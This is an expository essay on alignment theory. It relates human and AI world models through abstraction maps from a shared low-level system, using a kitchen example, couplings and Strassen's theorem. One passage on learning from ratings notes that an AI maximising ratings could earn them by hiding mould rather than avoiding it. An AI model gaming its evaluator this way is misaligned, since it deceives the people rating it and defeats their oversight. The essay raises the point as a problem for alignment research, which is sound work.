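# Relating human and AI world models through a shared low-level system

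## Two world models of one underlying system

A world model is the set of states, and expectations about them, that an agent uses to predict and plan. A cook's world model includes the expectation that milk left on the counter turns sour, and a robot vacuum cleaner's includes its position on a floor plan. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an artificial world model as a compact representation of an environment, which a system uses to predict how that environment may change. The cook and the robot each track a few distinctions and ignore everything else, including the individual molecules in the room. This compactness causes trouble because two agents in the same room can easily track different distinctions.

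When a person and an AI system have different world models, anyone who wants the AI to serve the person needs to know which states of one model correspond to which states of the other. One proposal relates the two models through a more detailed system that both summarize. A human state matches an AI state when at least one state of the detailed system fits both.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the vacuum cleaner to explain what a summary is. The world is the state of a real living room, and the world model is the robot's simplified position on a floor plan. A modelling function maps each state of the room to a state of the plan, which must be enough to determine how the robot moves. For simplicity, the paper leaves out the effects of actions and treats a world model only as a space of states.

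### Where different categories come from

An agent has reason to keep the distinctions that help with its task, and a trained AI's task is often a narrow kind of prediction. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests which distinctions survive such training. One test uses the board game Othello. It gives each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fits a sequence model to a small labelled sample, and examines the model's predictions for the rest, repeating this over many random labellings. A model that works with board positions should make the same prediction for two move sequences that end in the same position, and should often make different predictions when the positions differ. The tested models instead tended to make the same predictions for different positions that allow the same legal next moves. In another test, a network predicted the orbits of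 planets accurately, but when it was fine-tuned to output forces, the results fitted no law resembling Newton's.

The Othello result alone is a mild mismatch, because a person who knows the whole board can always work out which moves are legal. Relating the two models is harder when the person, like the AI, ignores some of the information on the board. Suppose the person groups positions only by who has more discs. The AI's grouping puts wins and losses together, because a finished game has no legal moves, whoever won. The person's grouping puts together many positions with quite different legal moves, so neither grouping can be worked out from the other.

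*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people directly, using 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. The researchers extracted embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, from more than 40 language models and used them to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is an identical grouping, the models scored about 0.55 at their best-matching layer, which is broad agreement with many mismatches. The match was much weaker within categories. For most models, the correlation with human judgements of how typical an item is (a robin is a very typical bird) stayed below 0.2. The study needed access to embeddings, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so it provides no direct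 evidence about the strongest systems.

People who share a vocabulary can still misunderstand each other, and the shared words may hide the misunderstanding. *Alignment Games* (2026) presents a framework for repairing such misunderstandings during joint work. It starts from the observation that two collaborators can use the same word while organising the situation around different attributes or priorities.

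### Why the mismatch matters

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. People care about trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, all of which they infer from light and sound. They care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy would not settle for a friend who merely looks happy.

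This rules out some easy ways of teaching an AI what a person wants. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures happen not to show it, so the person ranks that world as high as the others. An AI that learns from such rankings may conclude that people mainly want atrocities kept out of the news.

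So the AI should aim at the person's latent variables, but these may have no counterpart in the AI's model. Some have no counterpart anywhere, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth describes a dilemma in which an AI that plans with the human model inherits its errors, but an AI that plans with its own model may have no definition of what the person values.

Paul Christiano is less worried. His 2021 post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* tentatively concludes that events people have no concepts for are a problem only if they have consequences people do have concepts for, so people who can ask about those consequences, and who are otherwise a match for their AI, can protect themselves. That may well be right, but it assumes there is some way to map the AI's states to the person's.

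### Definitions and a small example

The low-level system, written L, is the more detailed description of which both world models are summaries. An abstraction map is a function that sends each low-level state to the state of a coarser model that it falls under. Each low-level state gets exactly one coarse state, though many low-level states usually share the same one. With H for the set of human states and A for the set of AI states, the two maps are

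f : L → H and g : L → A.

Two abstraction maps with the same source form a span, drawn as H ← L → A, with no arrow directly between H and A. The term comes from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them.

An abstraction map also divides L into groups, one for each coarse state that at least one low-level state maps to. The groups do not overlap and together cover all of L, so they form a partition, and each group is called a cell. For most purposes only the partition matters, since renaming the coarse states leaves it unchanged.

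In a kitchen example, an AI handles one food item at a time, and the low-level state is the item it is handling. The human model sorts food by whether it is fit to eat. The AI model sorts it by moisture, perhaps because the AI's job so far has been choosing containers. Both models have a separate state for frozen food. There are six items, and a second version of the example adds a seventh.

| Low-level state | Human state (f) | AI state (g) |
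|---|---|---|
| fresh bread | good | dry |
| fresh salad | good | moist |
| mouldy soup | spoiled | moist |
| rotten fruit | spoiled | moist |
| frozen peas | frozen | frozen |
| frozen stew | frozen | frozen |
| mouldy bread (seven-item version only) | spoiled | dry |

Suppose the person asks this AI to throw out the spoiled food. The AI's world model has no state for "spoiled". If the AI throws out everything moist, the salad goes too, and if it keeps everything moist, the rotten fruit stays. Even if the AI is willing to obey, it can't carry out the request using these categories.

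One model refines another when each of its states falls wholly inside a single state of the other. The AI model does not refine the human model, because its "moist" state contains both fresh salad, which is good, and mouldy soup, which is spoiled. The human model does not refine the AI model either, because its "good" state contains both fresh bread, which is dry, and fresh salad, which is moist. Two models are cross-cutting when neither refines the other. The two "frozen" states are equivalent because both maps assign exactly the peas and the stew to them, not because they share a name.

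A partition that refines a different one must have more cells, so two different partitions with the same number of cells, such as the three and three here, are always cross-cutting. This limits what the scores of Shani and colleagues can show, because they set the number of clusters equal to the number of human categories. Any clustering short of a perfect match therefore had to cut across the human one. A finer clustering might have nested inside the human categories much better.

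Christiano's post assumes refinement, which is the easier case. A function c maps AI states to human states, and the ideal AI reasons in its own model, applies c to the result, and uses the resulting human state to answer the person's question. The function can discard information. If the AI model includes bacteria and the human model has only "sick", c discards which bacteria live where, but the translation from AI states to human states still works. In the kitchen example, no such function exists, because it would have to map "moist" to a single human state.

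For a handful of food items, a capable AI would probably keep track of mould as well as moisture, and its model would then refine the person's. Whether this holds for everything a person cares about depends on which details the AI had reason to keep. The Othello models tested by Vafa and colleagues had lost some details.

In the six-item kitchen, fresh bread is the only dry item, so dry food is always good and spoiled food is always moist. Adding mouldy bread, which is spoiled and dry, removes both regularities. In the seven-item version, good and spoiled food can each be dry or moist, and outside the freezer the AI's state never determines the human's.

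### The low-level system is the world, not the network

In this proposal, L is the world that both models describe, here the food in the kitchen. A reader who knows some interpretability research might take L for a neural network, because much of the work on causal abstraction studies what a network computes. Causal abstraction relates a detailed causal model to a coarse one when intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. In that work, the detailed model is the network and the coarse model is an algorithm that a person can follow.

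Li and colleagues distinguish the world, W, from the network's activations, Z, which are the numbers its units produce as it runs. Their definition requires that a world model can be computed both from W, by a modelling function, and from Z, by some simple function, often a linear one. In one of their examples, a network predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, and a single neuron tracks the writer's sentiment. W, which corresponds to L, contains the writers and their feelings.

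An abstraction map gives the coarse state that is true of a low-level state, whatever the agent believes. If there is mould on the underside of the loaf, f maps the loaf to spoiled even if the person hasn't noticed and is reaching for the butter. Likewise, a faulty moisture sensor changes what the AI believes but does not change g. This fits Wentworth's point that people value the actual state of things. It also means that looking inside the network is not enough to determine g. Activations may show that the AI represents the loaf as dry, but one still has to know which loaves count as dry.

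### Earlier versions of the idea

Parts of the proposal appear in earlier work. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered a single agent that replaces its model of the world and must carry its utility function (a number for each state, measuring how much the agent wants it) from the old states to the new ones. For instance, an agent that learned classical physics might have a goal about the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects. In posts from August 2020 to June 2021, including *Generalised models as a category*, Stuart Armstrong went from a relation between two models to an underlying model that projects onto both. The present proposal works in the opposite direction, deriving the relation from the underlying system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable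 Oversight*, come closest to the span. They describe two ontologies as maps from the same set of trajectories (possible histories of an environment) and study when one translates into the other.

### Three questions for the proposal

All of this assumes that the two models describe the same thing. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a category theorist's review from 2022, states explicitly that comparing two world models presupposes that both are models of one external world. If we grant that, and grant for now that someone can write down both maps, three questions remain.

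Once L and the two maps are fixed, the correspondence is well defined as a set of matching pairs, but people want more from it than a list of pairs. The AI's state "moist" matches both "good" and "spoiled" in the human model, so it is not obvious what probability or value the AI should assign to "moist", or which of its actions corresponds to "throw out the spoiled food". A human state about ghosts has no matching AI state if L contains no ghosts.

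The correspondence between the two models may depend on the choice of L, the low-level description. A grocer and a chemist would describe the same kitchen in very different detail, and adding a single loaf of mouldy bread was enough to change what "dry" can mean for the person. If the correspondence changes with every such choice, the proposal has only moved the disagreement from the two models to the low-level description.

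A suitable L may not be available. Nobody has a complete physical description of a kitchen, let alone one with both abstraction maps worked out. Yet people pass concepts to one another all the time without such a description. Perhaps L can be much less detailed than physics, or perhaps people rely on some other method.

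## How two abstraction maps produce a correspondence

To find which human states go with which AI states, take the low-level states one at a time. For each state l, look up its human state f(l) and its AI state g(l), and write the two down as a pair. The resulting set of pairs is the induced correspondence, written R:

R = {(f(l), g(l)) : l in L}.

These are the matching pairs. Several low-level states may produce the same pair, but the pair counts only once.

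In the six-item kitchen, fresh bread gives (good, dry) and fresh salad gives (good, moist). Mouldy soup and rotten fruit both give (spoiled, moist), while the peas and the stew both give (frozen, frozen). Three human states and three AI states could form nine pairs, and the six items produce four of them. The table has a box for each possible pair.

| | AI: dry | AI: moist | AI: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
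| **Human: good** | fresh bread | fresh salad | |
| **Human: spoiled** | | mouldy soup, rotten fruit | |
| **Human: frozen** | | | frozen peas, frozen stew |

The filled boxes also form a partition of the food. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?*, a physics paper about coarse descriptions of detailed systems, uses the same construction. Intersecting each cell of one partition with each cell of the other produces a partition that refines both. Each pair in R therefore stands for one state of a joint model, such as "good and moist".

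### Reading the correspondence

A pair in R shows only that two states can occur together. The empty boxes make inference possible. Dry food is always good because the "dry" column has only one filled box, and spoiled food is always moist because the "spoiled" row has only one. Neither inference holds in reverse, since good food may be moist and moist food may be either good or spoiled. The filled box for "frozen" is the only one in its row and column, so "frozen" translates exactly in both directions.

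The seven-item version adds mouldy bread, which fills the box for (spoiled, dry) and so invalidates both inferences. The two frozen states still match exactly. If every box in the table were full, R would be useless, because any human state could go with any AI state.

Most requests concern a set of human states, and R can translate that set into AI states in two ways. The generous translation includes every AI state that matches at least one human state in the set. The strict translation includes only the AI states whose matches all lie in the set. For "spoiled", the generous translation is "moist" and the strict one is empty. These correspond to the AI's two bad options when the person asked it to throw out the spoiled food, which were to throw out the salad too or to keep the rotten fruit. For "good", the generous translation is "dry or moist" and the strict one is "dry". If the person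 just wants something safe to eat, the strict translation works well enough, because the AI offers the bread, though it never offers the salad.

Which translation is better depends on which mistake is worse and how common each kind of item is. R contains neither. A thousand fresh loaves produce the same single pair as one loaf, so a graded answer also needs probabilities.

The two translations agree for some sets. We can find these sets by treating each pair in R as a link between a human state and an AI state, and grouping all states connected by a chain of links. In the kitchen, "dry" links to "good", which links to "moist", which links to "spoiled", so these four states form one group. The two frozen states form another. Both models can exactly express the distinctions that don't split a group, and no others. In this example, the only useful one is whether the food is frozen.

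### When the correspondence is a function

If R assigned exactly one human state to each AI state, the AI could reason in its own terms and convert the answer to human terms at the end, as in Christiano's post. R would then be a function. *The Logic of Partitions* (Ellerman 2009) splits the definition of a function into two requirements: the relation must be defined everywhere, and it must be single-valued.

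R is defined for every AI state that at least one low-level state falls under. An AI state that nothing in L falls under, such as "steaming" in a kitchen with no hot food, has no partner. Set such states aside. The remaining requirement is that no AI state has two human partners, and this holds under a simple condition:

R is a function from AI states to human states exactly when any two low-level states that g merges are also merged by f.

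To prove it, first suppose that the condition holds and that an AI state a matches both h and h′. Then there are low-level states l and l′ with f(l) = h, f(l′) = h′, and g(l) = g(l′) = a. The condition implies that f(l) = f(l′), so h = h′. Conversely, suppose that R is a function and that g(l) = g(l′) = a. Both (f(l), a) and (f(l′), a) belong to R, and R matches a with only one human state, so f(l) = f(l′).

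The condition that f merges everything g merges is equivalent to the AI's partition refining the human one, which means that each cell of the AI's partition lies inside a single cell of the human one. Ellerman notes that every refinement comes with a unique map that sends each finer cell to the coarser cell containing it. That map is Christiano's function c, and R is the list of its input-output pairs.

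If the models cross-cut, R is therefore not a function over all states in either direction. If the AI model refines the human one but not vice versa, R is a function only from AI states to human states. If each refines the other, the two models have the same partition with different labels, and R is one-to-one.

Ellerman calls a pair of elements in different cells a "distinction" of the partition, and one partition refines another when it has all of the other's distinctions. We can therefore check the condition by comparing pairs. The six kitchen items form 15 pairs, of which the human model separates 12 and the AI model separates 11, but which pairs they separate matters more than how many. The AI fails to separate salad from soup or fruit, as the person does, and the person fails to separate bread from salad, as the AI does. A single such failure rules out a function from that model's cells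 to the other's, so an AI that draws many more distinctions than the person may still be unable to translate for them.

When the AI model fails the test, R also shows how much information it is missing. If the AI state with the most human partners has k of them, an argument in *What Is a Macrostate?* implies that the AI needs an extra variable with at least k values to recover the joint partition, and that k values are enough. "Moist" has two partners, so one yes-or-no variable is enough, such as whether the food has gone off. The same variable is still enough after the mouldy bread is added, because "dry" and "moist" then have two partners each. This is fairly encouraging, because the answer to one well-chosen question can be enough even when the two models cut across each other in many places. But someone has to know which question to ask, and the AI has to be able to answer it.

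### Chains of correspondences

If one correspondence relates the person to a third model and another relates that model to the AI, the two can be chained. Chaining matches a human state to an AI state whenever some state of the third model matches both, even if no low-level state maps to both the human state and the AI state.

Suppose the freezer has a sensor that classes each of the six items as frozen or unfrozen. "Spoiled" matches "unfrozen" because the soup is both, and "unfrozen" matches "dry" because the bread is both. Chaining these matches links "spoiled" to "dry", even though no item in the kitchen is both. This happens because the two matches depend on different items.

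Even translating a state into the other model and back can lead to a state incompatible with the original. "Good" matches "moist", and "moist" matches "spoiled", so a round trip through the AI model links "good" with "spoiled". No item can be both, because f gives each item only one human state.

Chaining correspondences through an intermediate model can add false links but never drops a true one. If a low-level state falls under both a human state and an AI state, it also falls under some intermediate state, so the chain links the two. Chaining adds no false links if the intermediate model refines at least one of the models at the ends. If it refines the AI's model, for example, each intermediate state determines the AI state. Any low-level state that falls under both the human state and the intermediate state must then fall under the AI state at the end of the chain, so the link is genuine.

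Ontology engineers faced these issues long before they came up in AI alignment. In their field, an ontology is a formal vocabulary of concepts and relations that lets databases and programs exchange information. In *Formalizing Ontology Alignment and its Operations with Category Theory*, Zimmermann, Krötzsch and colleagues (2006) define an alignment as two ontologies together with a third that maps into both. This is a span, and they call it a "V-alignment" because its diagram is V-shaped. They credit the definition to earlier work, including a 1999 paper by Bench-Capon and Malcolm. Aligning ontologies takes a lot of labour, so they wanted ways to reuse existing alignments, such as composing them.

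Their method of composing alignments, which category theorists call a pullback, shows where the false links come from. It builds a new common source by pairing elements from the two old sources whenever they map to the same element of the middle system. For the freezer sensor, this gives 16 pairs of unfrozen items and 4 pairs of frozen ones, and these 20 pairs replace the original six items as the low-level system. One of them is (soup, bread), which counts as spoiled on the human side and dry on the AI side. There may be no better option if the two alignments came from unrelated projects. But when both describe the same kitchen, the pullback discards the information that the soup and the bread are different items.

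Zimmermann and colleagues also found that plain V-alignments were too weak for many practical cases. The arrows in a V-alignment map concepts to equivalent concepts, so it cannot naturally express that "Woman" in one ontology is a subclass of "Person" in another. The span proposed here avoids this because its source contains things in the world instead of shared concepts. If every woman in L is also a person, R has no pair linking "woman" to "not a person", and the subclass relation follows, just as "dry implies good" followed in the kitchen example.

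One of their remedies was to label each link with a relation such as equality, inclusion, disjointness or partial overlap, and to compose the labels with a table. If two concepts both lie inside a middle concept, the table allows any of the five possible relations between them. This is correct for the sensor, because spoiled food and dry food both lie inside "unfrozen", and that does not determine whether spoiled food is ever dry. The labels do not recover the lost information, but they prevent the chain from producing a match that may not exist.

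### A version with features instead of states

So far, a world model has been a list of states with no structure. Real agents usually describe a situation by several features at once, and features come in degrees. Lang and Forré work out a version with such features, in which trajectories serve as L. The person's ontology λ assigns each trajectory ξ a list of numbers, λ(ξ), giving the strength of each feature in ξ. The AI's ontology λ̂ does the same with its own features, and it may have many more of them.

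A linear ontology translation is a linear map Ψ from the AI's features to the person's such that

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ,

or Ψ∘λ̂ = λ for short. Linear means that each human feature is a weighted sum of AI features, with the same weights for all trajectories. Apart from linearity, this is the familiar case in which the AI's description determines the person's. If two trajectories have identical AI features but different human ones, no Ψ exists.

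For Ψ to be linear, any linear relation among the AI's feature lists must also hold among the corresponding human lists. For example, if the AI features of one trajectory are exactly twice those of another, the human features must be too. The test for merged states is the special case where the relation is that two lists are equal. The requirement is necessary because a linear Ψ preserves linear relations. It is also sufficient, because Ψ can be defined to send any weighted sum of AI feature lists to the same weighted sum of the corresponding human lists, and the requirement guarantees that two ways of writing the same sum give the same result. Lang and Forré give conditions for Ψ to exist in terms of the kernels and images of linear maps, where the kernel is the set of inputs that a map sends to zero.

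A translation can exist even when no linear one does. Suppose an AI making dough has one feature, the amount of water, with strength 0, 1 or 2. The person also has one feature, whether the dough is workable, with strength 1 for the middle amount of water and 0 for the other two. The AI's feature determines the person's, so a function can translate between them by sending 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 0. But a linear map that sends 1 to 1 must send 2 to 2, not 0.

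Workability is not linear here because of how the AI encodes the amount of water. If the AI had a second feature, the square of that amount, workability would be twice the first feature minus the second, which is linear. A separate yes-or-no feature for each of the AI's three states would also work, because every function of the states would then be linear in those features. Re-encoding does not help in the six-item kitchen, where the AI's features are the same for salad and soup under any encoding. Only some of the human features translate in that case, including "frozen" but not "spoiled".

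### True features and believed features

Like an abstraction map, λ gives the features a trajectory actually has. A person rating an AI's behaviour responds instead to the features they believe it has, which Lang and Forré denote separately by ε. The difference matters for learning what someone values. Lang and Forré treat a trajectory's value as a weighted sum of its features, so learning a person's values means learning the weights.

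Suppose an AI makes toast, and a person gives toast a weight of 1 and mould a weight of −5. The person rates three breakfasts. In the table, the first number in each list is for toast and the second is for mould.

| Breakfast | True features λ | Believed features ε | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean toast | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| toast with mould underneath | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| toast with mould on top | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −4 |

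If the AI assumes that the ratings reflect the true features, the last two rows contradict each other. The least-squares fit then gives mould a weight of −2.5, half the person's actual dislike. An AI that simply maximises ratings has a worse problem, because it can get the same rating by hiding mould as by avoiding it. But if the AI matches the ratings to the believed features, all three rows fit and the weight comes out at −5. The AI can then apply that weight to the true features and conclude that the second breakfast was as bad as the third.

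This works only because the person saw the mould once. If all the mould were on the underside, its believed strength would always be zero, and we could not learn from any number of ratings how much the person minds it. In general, ambiguity remains whenever some change to the weights would alter the true value of a trajectory without changing any rating.

### Covering a person's model with a larger one

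The method needs λ and ε, but nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A second model, with its own true features λ̂ and believed features ε̂, covers the person's model if, for any weights the person might have, some weights in the second model produce both the same ratings and the same true values.

They show that the second model covers the first if a linear translation Ψ works for both true and believed features, meaning that Ψ∘λ̂ = λ and Ψ∘ε̂ = ε. The person's values are a weighted sum of human features, and each human feature is a weighted sum of the second model's features, so the values are also a weighted sum of the second model's features. The new weights depend only on Ψ and the old weights, so the same weights work for both true and believed features.

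For instance, suppose the second model distinguishes white mould from green mould. Ψ keeps the toast feature unchanged and adds the two mould features together, so the person's weights of 1 for toast and −5 for mould become 1 for toast, −5 for white mould and −5 for green mould. As long as Ψ exists, nobody has to find it. A learner can fit weights to the second model's features directly, without working out which of them make up the person's idea of mould.

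However, the ratings may not determine every weight in the larger vocabulary. Suppose the person has only ever noticed white mould. In the person's own model, those ratings determine the weight of all mould. In the larger model, they determine only the weight of white mould, so a learner could fit every rating while treating green mould as harmless. Covering guarantees that the correct weights are among the candidates. To be sure of recovering the person's values, the learner also needs all the weights that fit the ratings to give the same true value for every trajectory.

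Lang and Forré tentatively propose deriving such a model from a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. Its internal representations would supply the true features. An adapted version would mimic what the evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour, and its representations would supply the believed features. The learner would then use the evaluator's ratings to fit weights to the believed features, and apply the same weights to the true features.

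The proposal seems more plausible for foundation models than for the narrow systems that Vafa and colleagues tested. Training on an enormous amount of human writing tends to push a model to keep the distinctions that people write about. Shani and colleagues found only a weak match between language models and human judgements of typicality, but this is little evidence against the proposal because they did not test whether a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers could recover the human categories. Such a sum might exist even when the model's own clusters are quite unlike the person's.

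Mimicking beliefs may be the harder part, because the adapted model has to make the evaluator's mistakes and express them in the same features that the original model uses for the truth. If it detects mould under the toast that the evaluator missed, the learner will receive a good rating for a breakfast that both versions of the model class as mouldy, and will again infer that the evaluator doesn't much mind mould.

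## Translating beliefs and utilities with probabilities

An AI can learn from the induced correspondence R that moist food may be good or spoiled, but not how likely each is. Those probabilities depend on how common the foods are. We can give each item in the six-item kitchen a weight, the probability that the AI is handling that item, so that the weights add up to 1. Each pair in R then gets the combined weight of the items in its box. If every item has a weight of 1/6, the table of pairs becomes a table of probabilities.

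| | AI: dry | AI: moist | AI: frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: good** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Human: spoiled** | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Human: frozen** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Total** | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The right-hand column is the human model's distribution over its states, and the bottom row is the AI model's. A coupling is a joint probability distribution over human and AI states whose row and column totals are these two distributions. Any choice of weights on L produces a coupling C, which is zero for every pair of states outside R.

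Dividing each entry by its column total gives a translation rule:

P(h | a) = C(h, a) / P(a).

For example, P(good | moist) is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Dry food is good with probability 1. If an AI state has only one partner under R, that partner has probability 1 regardless of the weights.

The rule also works when the AI is unsure of its own state. Suppose a sensor reading leaves it 90% confident that an item is moist and 10% confident that it is dry. The probability that the item is good is then 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, and the probability that it is spoiled is 0.6. This assumes that the reading gives information about spoilage only through moisture. If the sensor also reacts to gases from rotting fruit, a strong reading is also direct evidence of rot, and 0.6 is too low.

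With these numbers, the AI can act sensibly when the person asks it to throw out the spoiled food. A moist item is spoiled with probability 2/3, so throwing it out is better on average if keeping a spoiled item is more than half as bad as wasting a good one.

We can now also assign probabilities to the round trip through the AI model, which linked "good" with "spoiled". Good food is equally likely to be dry or moist, so translating "good" into AI states and back gives "good" with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and "spoiled" with probability 1/3.

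### Beliefs that fit one underlying system

Nobody knows the weights for a real kitchen, and where they should come from is a separate question. But if we know only R and what each agent believes about its own states, we can still ask whether any weights would make both agents right.

Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, builds on an earlier theorem of his that answers this. His models consist of features and a distribution Q over the worlds that those features can describe. He connects two models by a relation r between their worlds. For r to count as a morphism, the category theorist's word for an arrow between two objects, it must satisfy

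Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁))

for every set E₀ of worlds in one model and every set E₁ in the other. Here r(E₀) contains every world related to at least one member of E₀, so it is the generous translation of E₀, and r⁻¹ translates in the other direction. He pictures probability flowing along the links between related worlds. All the probability that leaves E₀ must arrive somewhere in r(E₀), which may also receive probability from elsewhere.

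In the six-item kitchen, "spoiled" links only to "moist", so the person's probability for "spoiled" can't exceed the AI's probability for "moist". The two frozen states link only to each other, so their probabilities must be equal. If the person thinks half the food is spoiled and the AI thinks only 40% is moist, no weights on the six items make both right.

By the theorem, these conditions are also sufficient. Whenever they hold, there is an underlying model whose worlds are pairs of worlds, one from each model. Its distribution is non-zero only on related pairs, and projecting it onto either model gives that model's own distribution. The underlying model is therefore a span, and its distribution is a coupling.

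His proof starts with a rough guess and improves it. First, we send all the probability of each human state to a single AI state that it links to. With the totals in the table above, we might send all of "good" to "dry". The human totals are then correct, but "dry" has 1/3 when it should have 1/6, and "moist" has 1/3 when it should have 1/2. Next, we find a chain of links from an AI state with too much probability to one with too little. "Dry" links to "good", which links to "moist", so we can move 1/6 from the pair (good, dry) to the pair (good, moist), and every total is correct. In a longer chain, we move the same amount at each human state, from the AI state before it to the AI state after it, so only the totals of the two end states change.

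Such a chain always exists while any total is wrong. We can collect every AI state that chains from an overfull state can reach, and the human states those chains pass through. All the probability now in these AI states comes from these human states, which link to no AI states outside the collection. By the condition on r, these human states have at most as much probability in total as these AI states should have. But one of these AI states has too much, so another must have too little. Any guess with an error can therefore be improved. The possible guesses form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the smallest error, and that error must be zero.

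This result is the finite case of Strassen's theorem, known since the 1960s. *Couplings and Matchings* (Koperberg, 2022) derives it from first principles and shows that it is equivalent to Hall's marriage theorem, a 1935 result about when two groups of equal size can be paired off using only acceptable pairs. Koperberg also notes that one of the two inequalities is enough when both distributions have the same total. In the kitchen example, if the agents agree on the probability of frozen food, then good and spoiled together have the same probability as dry and moist together. Requiring spoiled to be at most as probable as moist is therefore the same as requiring dry to be at most as probable as good.

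The theorem guarantees that some underlying system fits both a person's beliefs and an AI's, but that system need not be the real kitchen. If R allows every pair, the inequalities hold for any two distributions, since we can always treat the two models as independent. So finding an underlying model is little evidence that two agents are describing the same thing.

### When the two sets of beliefs fix the coupling

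Armstrong notes that the distribution of the underlying model need not be unique. Whether it is depends largely on the shape of R, which can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each state and a line for each matching pair. If the graph has no cycles (loops of distinct lines), the two models' distributions completely determine the coupling.

If a graph has no cycles, the totals at its dots determine the probability on each line. As long as such a graph has any lines, it has a dot with exactly one line, and that line must carry all of the dot's probability. We can record that amount, subtract it from the total at the other end, remove the line and repeat until no lines are left. *Optimal Transport on Graphs and Stochastically Evolving Trees* (2026) uses this argument to show that the totals at the dots determine any flow through a graph without cycles.

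In the six-item kitchen, the unfrozen states form the path dry – good – moist – spoiled. "Dry" has only one line, so its entire probability of 1/6 goes to (good, dry). "Spoiled" also has only one line, so its 1/3 goes to (spoiled, moist). The pair (good, moist) gets the rest of "good", 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6. This recovers P(good | moist) = 1/3 without using the weights of individual items. If the person knows how much of the food is good and the AI knows how much is dry and moist, they can work out the translation together.

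This no longer holds if the food includes a loaf of mouldy bread. In the seven-item version, "good" and "spoiled" each link to both "dry" and "moist", and the four links form a cycle. Among the food that isn't frozen, if half is good and half is dry, these totals and the probability x of being both good and moist determine the other three entries.

| | AI: dry | AI: moist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
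| **Human: good** | 1/2 − x | x | 1/2 |
| **Human: spoiled** | x | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| **Total** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Any x from 0 to 1/2 is possible, so P(good | moist), which equals 2x, can be anything from 0 to 1. If x is 0, all the moist food is spoiled, and if x is 1/2, all of it is good. Neither agent could distinguish these kitchens using its own statistics, however long it kept records.

Varying x is an example of a general move in Koperberg's proof, which alternately adds and subtracts a small amount of probability around a cycle. Each state gains on one of its lines what it loses on the other, so its total stays the same. If every pair on the cycle has positive probability to begin with, this gives a different coupling. A cycle in R doesn't allow another coupling if the totals rule out this change, for example if all the food is good.

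*Combinatorics and Geometry of Transportation Polytopes* (De Loera and Kim, 2013) surveys the mathematics of the set of all tables with given row and column totals. One motivation is data security, where the question is how much a thief could learn about the entries of a confidential table if an agency published only its totals. Similarly, an AI that knows only the two agents' separate beliefs knows the totals but not the entries. If every pair is possible, the totals leave (p − 1)(q − 1) entries free in a table with p rows and q columns. This is one entry for the unfrozen kitchen and 81 for ten human states and ten AI states. In general, the number of free entries is the number of matching pairs, minus the number of states, plus the number of connected groups.

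The free numbers don't always matter much. If 90% of the food is good and 90% is moist, at least 80% must be both, so P(good | moist) lies between 0.89 and 1. An even split is the worst case for this kitchen. A single measurement, such as checking a sample of moist food for mould, would also narrow x directly.

### Beliefs that do not fit

Real models are often slightly wrong, and then no coupling on R has the right totals. Armstrong's example is the ideal gas laws, which only approximate a model of atoms bouncing around. He therefore drops the inequalities and requires only that every state with positive probability in one model be related to at least one state with positive probability in the other. He defines the mismatch, written d here, as the smallest total change to the two distributions that would make them satisfy the inequalities.

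Suppose the freezer is empty, so the kitchen contains only the four unfrozen items of the original six. The person thinks that 50% of the food is spoiled, and the AI thinks that 40% is moist. Raising "moist" by 0.1 and lowering "dry" by 0.1 would make the two beliefs match, so the total change, d, is 0.2. We could also lower "spoiled" and raise "good", or divide the change between the agents. Armstrong proves that for any α from 0 to 1, an underlying model exists whose projections differ from the first model by αd and from the second by (1 − α)d. If the person's model is the first, α = 0 attributes all the error to the AI, and α = 1 attributes it all to the person. With α = 1/2, both "spoiled" and "moist" move to 45%. The mathematics doesn't determine α, so someone has to judge whose beliefs are more reliable.

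Koperberg gives a version of Strassen's theorem that allows a different repair. A coupling can put at least 1 − ε of its probability on R exactly when no set breaks the inequality by more than ε. Here ε is 0.1, so we can keep both agents' beliefs unchanged if we let 10% of the probability fall outside R, on the pair (spoiled, dry). None of the four items is both spoiled and dry, but mouldy bread is. So it may be that both agents are right and the list of low-level states is incomplete.

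Armstrong suggests using d to measure the severity of an ontological crisis, the change of model that de Blanc studied. A low d can mean that the old and new models make similar predictions, or that the situations where they differ are unlikely. But d seems a poor guide to how much is at stake for a person, because it doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about those unlikely situations. For example, a disagreement about a rare poison would have very little effect on d.

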